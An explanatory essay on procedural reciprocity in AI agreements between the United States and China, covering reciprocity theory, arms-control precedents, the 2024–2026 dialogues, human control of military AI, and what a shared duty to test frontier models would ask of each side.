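# Procedural reciprocity in AI agreements between technologically unequal powers

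## What makes an agreement equal in form but not in content?

In procedural reciprocity, two states take on identically worded duties, but the agreement does not limit how powerful either side's AI systems can be, and each side keeps its results to itself. For example, two governments might each promise to test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions, or to warn the other of a serious accident involving an AI system.

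Interest in such promises comes mostly from the rivalry between the United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each sees AI as critical to its contest with the other, and doubts that they can agree on mutually binding rules "with real teeth" for now. The two countries are also unequal. The leading state is the one with the stronger AI systems at a given time and the other is the trailing state, though these roles can differ by field and change over time.

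### Reciprocity and equal value

Whelan's *Reciprocity in Public International Law* opens with a 1980 remark by the French jurist Emmanuel Decaux that everyone believes they know what reciprocity is until they try to analyse it, at which point it becomes blurry. Political scientists usually start from Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), which tried to clarify the concept. As Peeler's *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (2018) sets it out, Keohane's definition has two parts, contingency and rough equivalence. Contingency means that what A does depends on what B did before, good for good and bad for bad. Rough equivalence means that what A gives is worth about as much as what it gets.

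Keohane then distinguished two forms of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity, according to the abstract in International Organization (1986), is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. For example, one country cuts its steel tariff because another has just cut its own, or scraps some missiles because the other side did. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, the partner may be a whole group, and the exchange depends more on a sense of obligation. Peeler's example is the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member extends a trade concession to all other members, regardless of what each has recently given in return.

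Contingency has a well-known justification in game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does best by cheating while the other complies, yet both are worse off if both cheat than if both comply. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament in which the game was played repeatedly. The simplest of the 15 entries, tit-for-tat, won by cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 strategies, whose designers had seen the results of the first. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) recounts these results but cautions that evidence that governments behave this way is mixed. Tit-for-tat also requires knowing the other player's last move, which the tournament provided automatically. A government can notice that a promised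 warning never came, but it will find it much harder to notice that a rival's laboratory ran a sloppy test.

Procedural reciprocity only partly fits Keohane's specific form. The partners are named and the duties are precise, but the duties are equivalent only in wording and can be worth very different amounts to the two sides. If both states promise to test every model above a certain level of ability, but only the leading state has such models, then only that state has anything to do. *Who owes whom, how much, and when* (2002) criticises scholars for recognising just two patterns of reciprocity, one that insists on equal value and strict conditions, and its opposite. A bargain that is strict about the form of a duty but relaxed about its value fits neither.

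Unequal partners have long made exchanges like this. Keohane notes in a footnote that a patron sometimes gives a client more in material goods than it receives, and that theorists of social exchange count the client's deference as making up the difference. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss wrote that reciprocity is not always equality, a line Ramel (2018) uses as an epigraph in *How to understand international society differently*.

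Whelan describes reciprocity in international law as the interdependence of the rights and obligations that states owe each other. It rests on states being equal in law even where they are unequal in fact, so one state should neither carry more obligations than another nor draw a greater advantage. Identical duties guarantee equal obligations but not equal advantage, because a procedure can apply to every party and still favour some. Mertenskoetter and Stewart (2018) studied trade agreements in which strong states secured requirements for how other countries make regulations, and concluded that such requirements can "stack the deck" for well-organised business interests. Trade regulation is some distance from AI safety, so for AI agreements the finding is only a warning that much depends on who drafts the procedure.

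### Duties to act and duties to achieve

International law distinguishes obligations of conduct, which are duties to carry out an action, from obligations of result, which are duties to bring about an outcome. The distinction seems to suit this kind of promise. The International Court of Justice used it in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, 2025). According to *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, an obligation of conduct requires best efforts and due diligence towards an aim, such as cooperating on technology that lowers emissions. A state breaches it by failing to use all the means at its disposal. The firm's example of an obligation of result is adopting national climate policies.

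That example shows how hard the line is to draw. Adopting a policy is an act, yet the court treated it as a result. By the same reasoning, a lawyer could call "test before release" an obligation of result, since the test has either taken place or it hasn't. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission approved in 2001, which are the standard modern statement of the rules on breach, omit the distinction, and some jurists think it useless.

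The distinction between promising an outcome and promising an action still matters here. If a state promises that no model will be able to help design a pathogen, holding it to that promise means finding out what its models can do. If it promises only to test for that ability, it could run the test, get an alarming result, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. Requiring more than a test means adding a second duty about what follows from a bad result, and that duty starts to look like a limit.

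Best-efforts duties and fixed procedures also differ in content, even when both are equal on paper. A duty to use "all the means at its disposal" requires more of a state with more means, while a rule such as "send a message within 24 hours" requires the same of every state.

### Three kinds of bargain

Some agreements have unequal terms written into the text. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan all accepted limits on their battleship fleets, in a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, and Japan 315,000.

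Equal limits are easier to agree on when states already have similar capabilities. New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A common limit needs a common unit, and even here the negotiators had to invent part of one by counting each heavy bomber as a single warhead, however many weapons it could carry. AI has no such agreed unit. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) question whether AI lends itself to the kind of regulation that classical arms control pursued.

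The last kind is equal procedures, and Kühn and Williams give the clearest example. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other before they launch intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not limit how many they may launch. China and Russia also have a launch-notification arrangement, although their arsenals are very unequal, and Acton, McDonald and Vaddi have proposed a single agreement for the United States, Russia and China. It is far harder to imagine all three signing a ceiling on their arsenals. Kühn and Williams quote an American commission's judgement that Beijing will not enter negotiations that "lock in U.S. or Russian advantages". A duty to notify would not do this because it sets no ratio between arsenals.

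An agreement on behaviour also leaves the existing ratio between the parties unchanged. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* rates agreements on norms of behaviour as a possible source of stability, but a less concrete one than verifiable cuts in weapons. Kühn and Williams raise a sharper concern about their own proposal. They note that somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible, and that research on informal institutions suggests loose arrangements constrain powerful states least.

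"Procedural reciprocity" is a descriptive label for this last kind of bargain. Neither arms control nor international law seems to have a settled definition of it, and the nearest established ideas differ from it. Kühn and Williams's behavioral arms control covers informal initiatives aimed at actions rather than capabilities, including promises to refrain, such as a pledge not to test a particular orbital missile, as well as duties to do something. In Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. By Keohane's standard this is hardly reciprocity, because neither country's actions depend on the other's. It may be more realistic for that reason, since a duty that a state would carry out anyway doesn't collapse when the other side defaults. But an agreement that requires nothing more than this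 changes very little.

### What a state reveals about a procedure

A state that has promised to follow a procedure can tell its partner that it carried the procedure out, how it did so, and what it found. The table gives examples of each for the three duties most often proposed for AI.

| Duty | That it was done | How it was done | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Tests took place before this release | Which dangers the testers looked for, by what method, and who the testers were | Scores, and what the model was able to do |
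| Keep humans in charge of a military decision | An order to that effect is in force | Where in the chain of command the human sits, and what that person sees | How often humans overruled the system, and how it performed in exercises |
| Warn of serious incidents | The line is staffed and a warning went out | The criteria for calling an incident serious | The cause, the system involved and the weakness it exposed |

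Procedural reciprocity usually stops short of capability disclosure, which means telling a rival what one's systems can do. The transparency that proves compliance may also expose vulnerabilities, a problem that Lamberth and Scharre (2023) take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. For example, a missile launch notice under the 1988 agreement gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, but not how well the missile flew.

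Governments already regulate AI companies at home in a similar way, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls procedural transparency. Its American example is the 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which relied on standardised testing and reporting and did not require developers to disclose training data or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Its Chinese example is the system of algorithm filings and security assessments under the Cyberspace Administration of China. The parallel is only partly useful, because a domestic regulator can demand to see more if a filing looks thin and has courts and penalties behind it, which a foreign government lacks.

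The middle column is delicate because, as Sheehan warns, in some areas only a fine line separates working out how to test for a new capability from working out how to build it, so a detailed account of a test can help a competitor build the capability. He still counts shared approaches to such testing among the most valuable results that talks between the two countries could produce. If Chinese officials tell Americans that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans have no reason to believe it. But dialogue often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That doesn't guarantee action, but Sheehan argues that, considered alongside the other side's interests, it helps in judging what that side might do.

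### How far apart the United States and China are

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. This gap roughly approximates the one between the United States and China, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and American companies make most of the strongest closed ones. The approximation is imperfect because it would count a closed Chinese model on the leading side and an open American one on the trailing side.

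In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The low end matches Epoch's figure, and the high end is nearly double it. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of ability.

A lag in months is also a weaker measure of the difference in ability than it seems. If some measured ability doubles every four months, a model four months behind has half of it and a model seven months behind has about 30 per cent. If the ability doubles once a year, the same lags leave the trailing model with roughly 80 and 67 per cent. So a constant lag becomes a wider gap in ability whenever the whole field speeds up.

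Sheehan says that Chinese researchers have access to far less computing power because of American export controls on chips, but have been very inventive regardless. The effect of a chip shortage is hard to measure as a number of months behind. A country with few chips might train a model close to the best and still be unable to run nearly as many copies, so comparing the two countries' best models would understate the difference in what they can do.

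China may well lead on rules and procedures. Sheehan credits it with the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, developed over four years, which include mandatory registration and testing of models. He sees the United States as ahead in technical safety research. The Chinese tests grew out of a different concern, as the early regulations dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online. Under a promise to test models, Beijing would therefore have to apply its existing testing system to new dangers, while Washington would have to build more of such a system.

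The measure that triggers a shared duty affects when the duty applies to each state. If the trigger is a level of model capability, the duty reaches the leading state first and the trailing state some months later, perhaps four to seven if the cyber lag holds and is typical. If the trigger is the amount of computing power used in training, a trailing state that gets good results from few chips could stay below the threshold for much longer, even with similarly capable models.

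## What have the United States and China promised each other about AI so far?

American and Chinese leaders have made one joint statement about human control of nuclear weapons, and their governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has promised the other that it will test its models. The evidence for the broader promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer in November 2026.

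### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes the meeting as a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The talks were supposed to deal with military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade.

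In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most precise statement about AI that the two countries share. It requires human control of that one decision, but it doesn't limit how many weapons either side has or keep AI out of the systems that detect an attack and carry orders.

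Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises his proposals, published in May 2026, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would extend the statement to Britain, France and Russia, and have Washington and Beijing agree on red lines and work out detailed ways to assess the risks.

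Commentators disagree about how much the 2024 statement achieved. The site aisafetychina treats it as a result of the Geneva talks, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, "not the adherence to the policy". They think each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. If so, the statement lacks the contingency that Keohane's definition of reciprocity requires.

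The American record supports this reading, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions. But the announcement still had some value to Washington. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment made by the United States, Britain and France. China did so six months later, which gave Washington a public statement it had asked for, even if China did not change how it would handle its weapons.

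### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model to the public. During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

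The two governments described the agreement differently. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI between the presidents and an agreement to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. Bessent said in an interview during the summit that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said the protocol would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which include terrorists and criminal hackers. He also said the two countries could have this conversation because the United States was "in the lead".

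If Bessent's protocol had become binding, it would have worked more like an uneven limit than a procedure. Chinese developers release almost all their models with open weights, so they can't choose who uses them. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use safety talks to push China away from open release, because Beijing would see this as a way of holding back Chinese AI. They add that the United States doesn't restrict its own open models and has encouraged them since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Neither government mentioned non-state actors in the sentences on AI it published in September.

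American commentators also disagreed about what kind of exchange to pursue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The industry analyst Paul Triolo expected a more limited arrangement for managing crises, in which the two governments would define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even that was too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly and share their methods, without the two sides trading concessions.

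The results so far most resemble a proposal that Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, published just before the summit. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a channel for communicating about incidents. By November the two governments had agreed to set up the incident channel, and Bessent had said he expected the technical exchanges.

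### The September texts

Bessent had suggested in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable. The talks took about four months to begin. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, which ended the next day.

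The White House published its account of the visit late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th. The table compares the two accounts' sentences on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
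| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

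The two versions match closely on substance. Both mention a "next" exchange, presumably because the commerce ministry's first dialogue had already taken place. The American version describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese version describes it as one the two sides have agreed to create. The dates also differ only slightly, although "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

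The difference in name could matter more. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. Beijing did not fully confirm this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", while continuing to write "artificial intelligence".

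The Trump administration uses the two terms to mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and by that definition an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident". If a future administration went back to the usual meaning, the two governments could disagree about whether a given accident belonged on the channel.

Neither text obliges the governments to do much. The commitment to "exchange views" requires them to act, but a government can fulfil it by attending a meeting and talking. The two sides agreed to create a channel for incidents, but this doesn't yet commit them to using it. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News'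 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which appears to be a separate effort.

The setting of the first dialogue is awkward given what happened in Geneva. The Chinese spokesperson placed the AI talks "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said that follow-up work would continue there. On the American side, Bessent, whose job is economic policy, focused on creating the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping the AI talks separate from export controls and including both senior officials and technical experts in each delegation. A trade forum makes that separation harder, because chip restrictions are an obvious subject for trade negotiators.

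The leaders had different aims. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi was less relaxed in his public remarks at the White House, calling for AI development to be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

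Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November 2026, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes exchanges between the two countries. The Treasury published the text as prepared for delivery. In the speech's main sentence on safety procedures, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology".

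Exchanging best practices for testing means comparing methods, which a government could do without testing anything. "Expect" is an even weaker commitment, since it describes what the speaker thinks will happen. Bessent used firmer language about the incident channel, which the two sides had already agreed to create. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting either nation "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". That phrase is only an American description, and it narrows the September wording a little, because an alert about one's own models is more specific than a channel for AI incidents.

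The two sides were still building these arrangements in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that they had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Chinese state media report on the same speech, describes the countries as "currently establishing" a dialogue to guard against shared risks, but leaves out testing, human judgment and the channel.

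Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Their public positions had hardly changed since September. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but also said "we have to watch it".

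It is unclear whether the round of dialogue due in November took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between presidents counts, the two countries kept to the schedule. But neither Reuters' report on the Shenzhen outcome nor a later one by the American broadcaster VOA mentions a session between officials or experts, the kind of meeting where one side could learn how the other tests its models. The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

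The following table sorts the record by what each item requires and who has stated it.

| Date | Item | Kind | Who stated it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting on AI | Talks | Both sides took part |
| Nov 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Procedure, for one decision | Both presidents affirmed it |
| May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Talks | Both sides announced it separately |
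| May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Possible limit, never spelled out | Bessent, in interviews |
| Sept 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Talks | Both sides, in separate written texts |
| Sept 2026 | A channel for incidents | Procedure, still to be set up | Both sides, in separate written texts |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Exchange of best practices on testing and human judgment | Talks | Bessent, in a prepared speech |
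| Nov 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | Procedure | Bessent, in an interview |

Since May 2026, both governments have committed in writing to talking and to building a channel. Bessent is the only source for the reported promises that would affect how either country develops or uses AI. He may have described them accurately, but no published Chinese text would contradict a Chinese official who denied them.

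### The human-control promise

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has the fullest quotations. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

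There is no text, so the only wording is Bessent's, and he gave three versions in one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part, including how to route a supply truck. The second covers only major actions, but for as long as they last, and the third covers the launch of a major operation.

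The 2024 sentence was tighter because it required human control over the use of nuclear weapons, an act that is easy to recognise. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but requires human involvement rather than control.

A government could judge whether an operation is "major" by the number of troops and weapons involved or by its likely consequences. These tests give different results for a single drone strike on a foreign leader, which is small but could start a war, and for a cyberattack that disables a power grid without any soldier leaving a base. A defensive system that fires on incoming missiles may not be conducting an "operation" at all, yet automated decisions are most common in such systems because people react too slowly to make them.

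"Involved" is just as vague. A general who approves a campaign is involved in it, even if software then picks every target. An officer who approves each target is involved more closely, but may have only a few seconds to decide and a machine's recommendation to rely on. Someone might also supervise a system that acts by itself, with the power to stop it. All of these would satisfy Bessent's third version of the rule. It is hard to name a major operation by either country that would have broken it, since somebody has to give the order.

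Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An army could then have a human at every step and still let the software decide. Liao also said that there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide what "major" should cover, since a rule about human involvement is most useful where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

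#### Existing policy on each side

Both countries already had policies on human control before the Shenzhen meeting. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are fielded. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive applies to the design and use of weapons, whereas Bessent's rule is about launching operations. A senior American official already has to order a major operation, so the new promise would change American practice little.

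China has set out its position mainly in papers for international meetings. In a 2021 paper on military AI, submitted to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, China called on countries to keep the relevant weapons under human control and to make sure that people can halt them at any time. A 2018 Chinese paper defined the lethal autonomous weapons of concern very narrowly, as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that attacked indiscriminately, and that could develop beyond human expectations by learning. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so countries would give up little by banning it.

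These papers are diplomatic positions, and they don't show what orders the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has given its units. Liao says that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions and act faster than its adversaries, which makes careful human review harder. But the Communist Party insists on commanding the army itself and has reason to distrust any system that might act without orders. Xi's repeated phrase about keeping AI under human control is the closest he has come in public to confirming what Bessent reported. In September, however, he used it about AI development in general, not the launch of military operations.

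Each side could therefore accept Bessent's rule without changing its published policy, much as MacCarthy and Schonander argue both did in 2024. They recommend the 2024 statement as a model for what the new dialogue might produce. The November version is less valuable because the main result in 2024 was a shared public sentence, and this time there isn't one.

#### Would the rule cost both militaries the same?

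Requiring a person to take part in a decision adds time, and the same delay can matter more to one military than to another. Suppose that one military's systems can go from detecting a target to striking it in 2 minutes without human review, while its rival's take 60 minutes. Adding a 10-minute review to both would raise these times to 12 and 70 minutes, so the first military would go from being 30 times as fast to about six times as fast. The gap between them would still be 58 minutes, so how much the faster side loses depends on whether its advantage came from being ahead by a fixed time or from fitting many more strikes into a day.

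The slower military may lose even less than this. If its 60 minutes already include an officer's review, the rule affects only the side that had automated the step.

This would make the rule favour the slower side only if it required a real review. A military can also satisfy a duty of "involvement" with an officer who approves each recommendation in two seconds, which would place almost no burden on either side and provide almost no protection. A definition strict enough to change what armed forces do would also make the burden more unequal. But for decisions that take days anyway, such as whether to begin an invasion, even a thorough review would add little burden for either side.

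It isn't obvious which country would be faster. American companies make the stronger AI models, but a military's speed also depends on its sensors, communications, training and willingness to let junior officers act. The PLA's interest in speed suggests it doesn't intend to be the slower side. If each country expects to be faster in some kinds of fighting and slower in others, both might accept the rule, though each would want to define "major" in a way that exempts the areas where it is fast.

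The benefit of a slower decision is more evenly shared. Xiao Qian warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A person who checks before responding might catch the error, which would benefit both countries whichever one made it.

### Limits outside the agreements

During these talks, the United States was unilaterally restricting China's access to AI. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still reserves the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

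On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to The Straits Times, the measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power over the internet without importing chips. Bessent said on 20 November that the most advanced chip China could buy, under licence, was still the H200, which he called Nvidia's "second tier" AI chip. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind".

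In that interview Bessent insisted that the human-involvement agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. He thus held that the two countries could share rules about how to use AI while Washington tried to keep China from catching up. The reported military promise would bind both sides equally on paper, but the measure that affects how much computing power China can use is the chip restrictions, which bind only China.

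## What would a shared duty to test one's own models ask of each side?

A testing agreement could consist of one sentence: "each party shall ensure that its most capable models are tested for dangerous abilities before release". Neither government has proposed such a clause, and Bessent has spoken only of exchanging testing practices. The clause is still a useful example because Washington and Beijing would have to settle something about almost every phrase in it.

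### Which models the clause covers

Read literally, "its most capable models" means each state's own best models, however they compare with the other's. A Chinese company would have to test a new model if it was among China's best, even if American companies had offered stronger ones for six months. This definition comes closest to treating the two states alike, since each always has a best model. Testing the weaker state's models would still be useful, because a weaker open-weight model may do more harm than a stronger closed one, whose developer can refuse requests and shut accounts.

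Neither country currently defines coverage this way. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that sets up testing for "covered frontier models". Under its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model is covered when its "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the benchmarking process is classified. The government met its 1 August deadline for the wider framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models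 remains hidden* (2026).

China's rules depend on how a company uses a model. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude technology that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Cyberspace Administration's filing system as the main clearance step for public services. A company therefore needs clearance to offer the public a chatbot built on a mediocre model, but not to keep a far stronger model in-house.

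A shared clause could let each government keep its own definition of which models to test. Washington would test models that are good at hacking, Beijing would test models with a public audience, and both could truthfully claim to have complied. A common definition would avoid this, but American officials would have to tell Beijing roughly how good at hacking a model must be before they worry about it. According to the Asia Society paper, the benchmark is secret partly because a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations.

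### How the trigger shifts the burden

Suppose the two governments agreed on a fixed threshold. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, its hardest simulated attack on a company network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. If completing Zero Energy were the trigger, OpenAI would have duties immediately, while Chinese developers would have none until one of their models caught up, four to seven months later by the institute's July estimate. The institute has not yet run the test on other companies' models, so others may already qualify.

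A shared duty to test would burden the leading state first. The American order provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. If that access delayed every American release by 30 days while Chinese releases went ahead, it would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because government testers can work while a company finishes its own preparations. Chinese models would face the same wait once they crossed the threshold. The trailing state would also have a small advantage, because others would already have worked out how to run the tests.

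If releasing open weights triggered the duty to test, the burden would shift the other way. A company can release a closed model in stages and withdraw it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to partners in a security programme, which MacCarthy and Schonander say has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It released the safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it after the government's export control order three days later. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, because others already have copies.

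That is a good technical reason to require the most thorough testing before anyone publishes weights, including tests of what the model can do after a user has removed its safeguards. The rule would apply to every developer in both countries but would mostly affect Chinese ones. Beijing could therefore distrust it for the same reason as any other pressure against open release, even if the Americans who drafted it cared only about safety.

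The phrase "before release" also favours American developers because it leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and some of the strongest American models are used that way for months. Covering internal use too would move more of the burden back to the United States. To share the work more evenly, negotiators could require one set of tests before a company relies heavily on a model internally and a stricter set before it publishes the weights.

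### Who does the testing

The words "shall ensure" make a government answerable for what private companies do. The United States is less able to promise this. The testing section of the June order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models, so companies take part in testing by choice.

The major American AI laboratories have so far chosen to let the government test their models. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated, so all five major American laboratories now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI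 models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

If a company walked away from its agreement, the United States could break an international promise, with no domestic law to make the company comply. The government can put pressure on companies in other ways, as the export control order against Anthropic showed. But that order restricted who could use two models, and such an order would be poorly suited to making a company run a test.

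CAISI is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director was out within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could politicise the center's findings, while others thought it could bring more influence and money. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of its published work carries the old one.

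Other American agencies have some of the expertise. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to assess whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The NSA has the strongest position under the June order because it determines which models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors.

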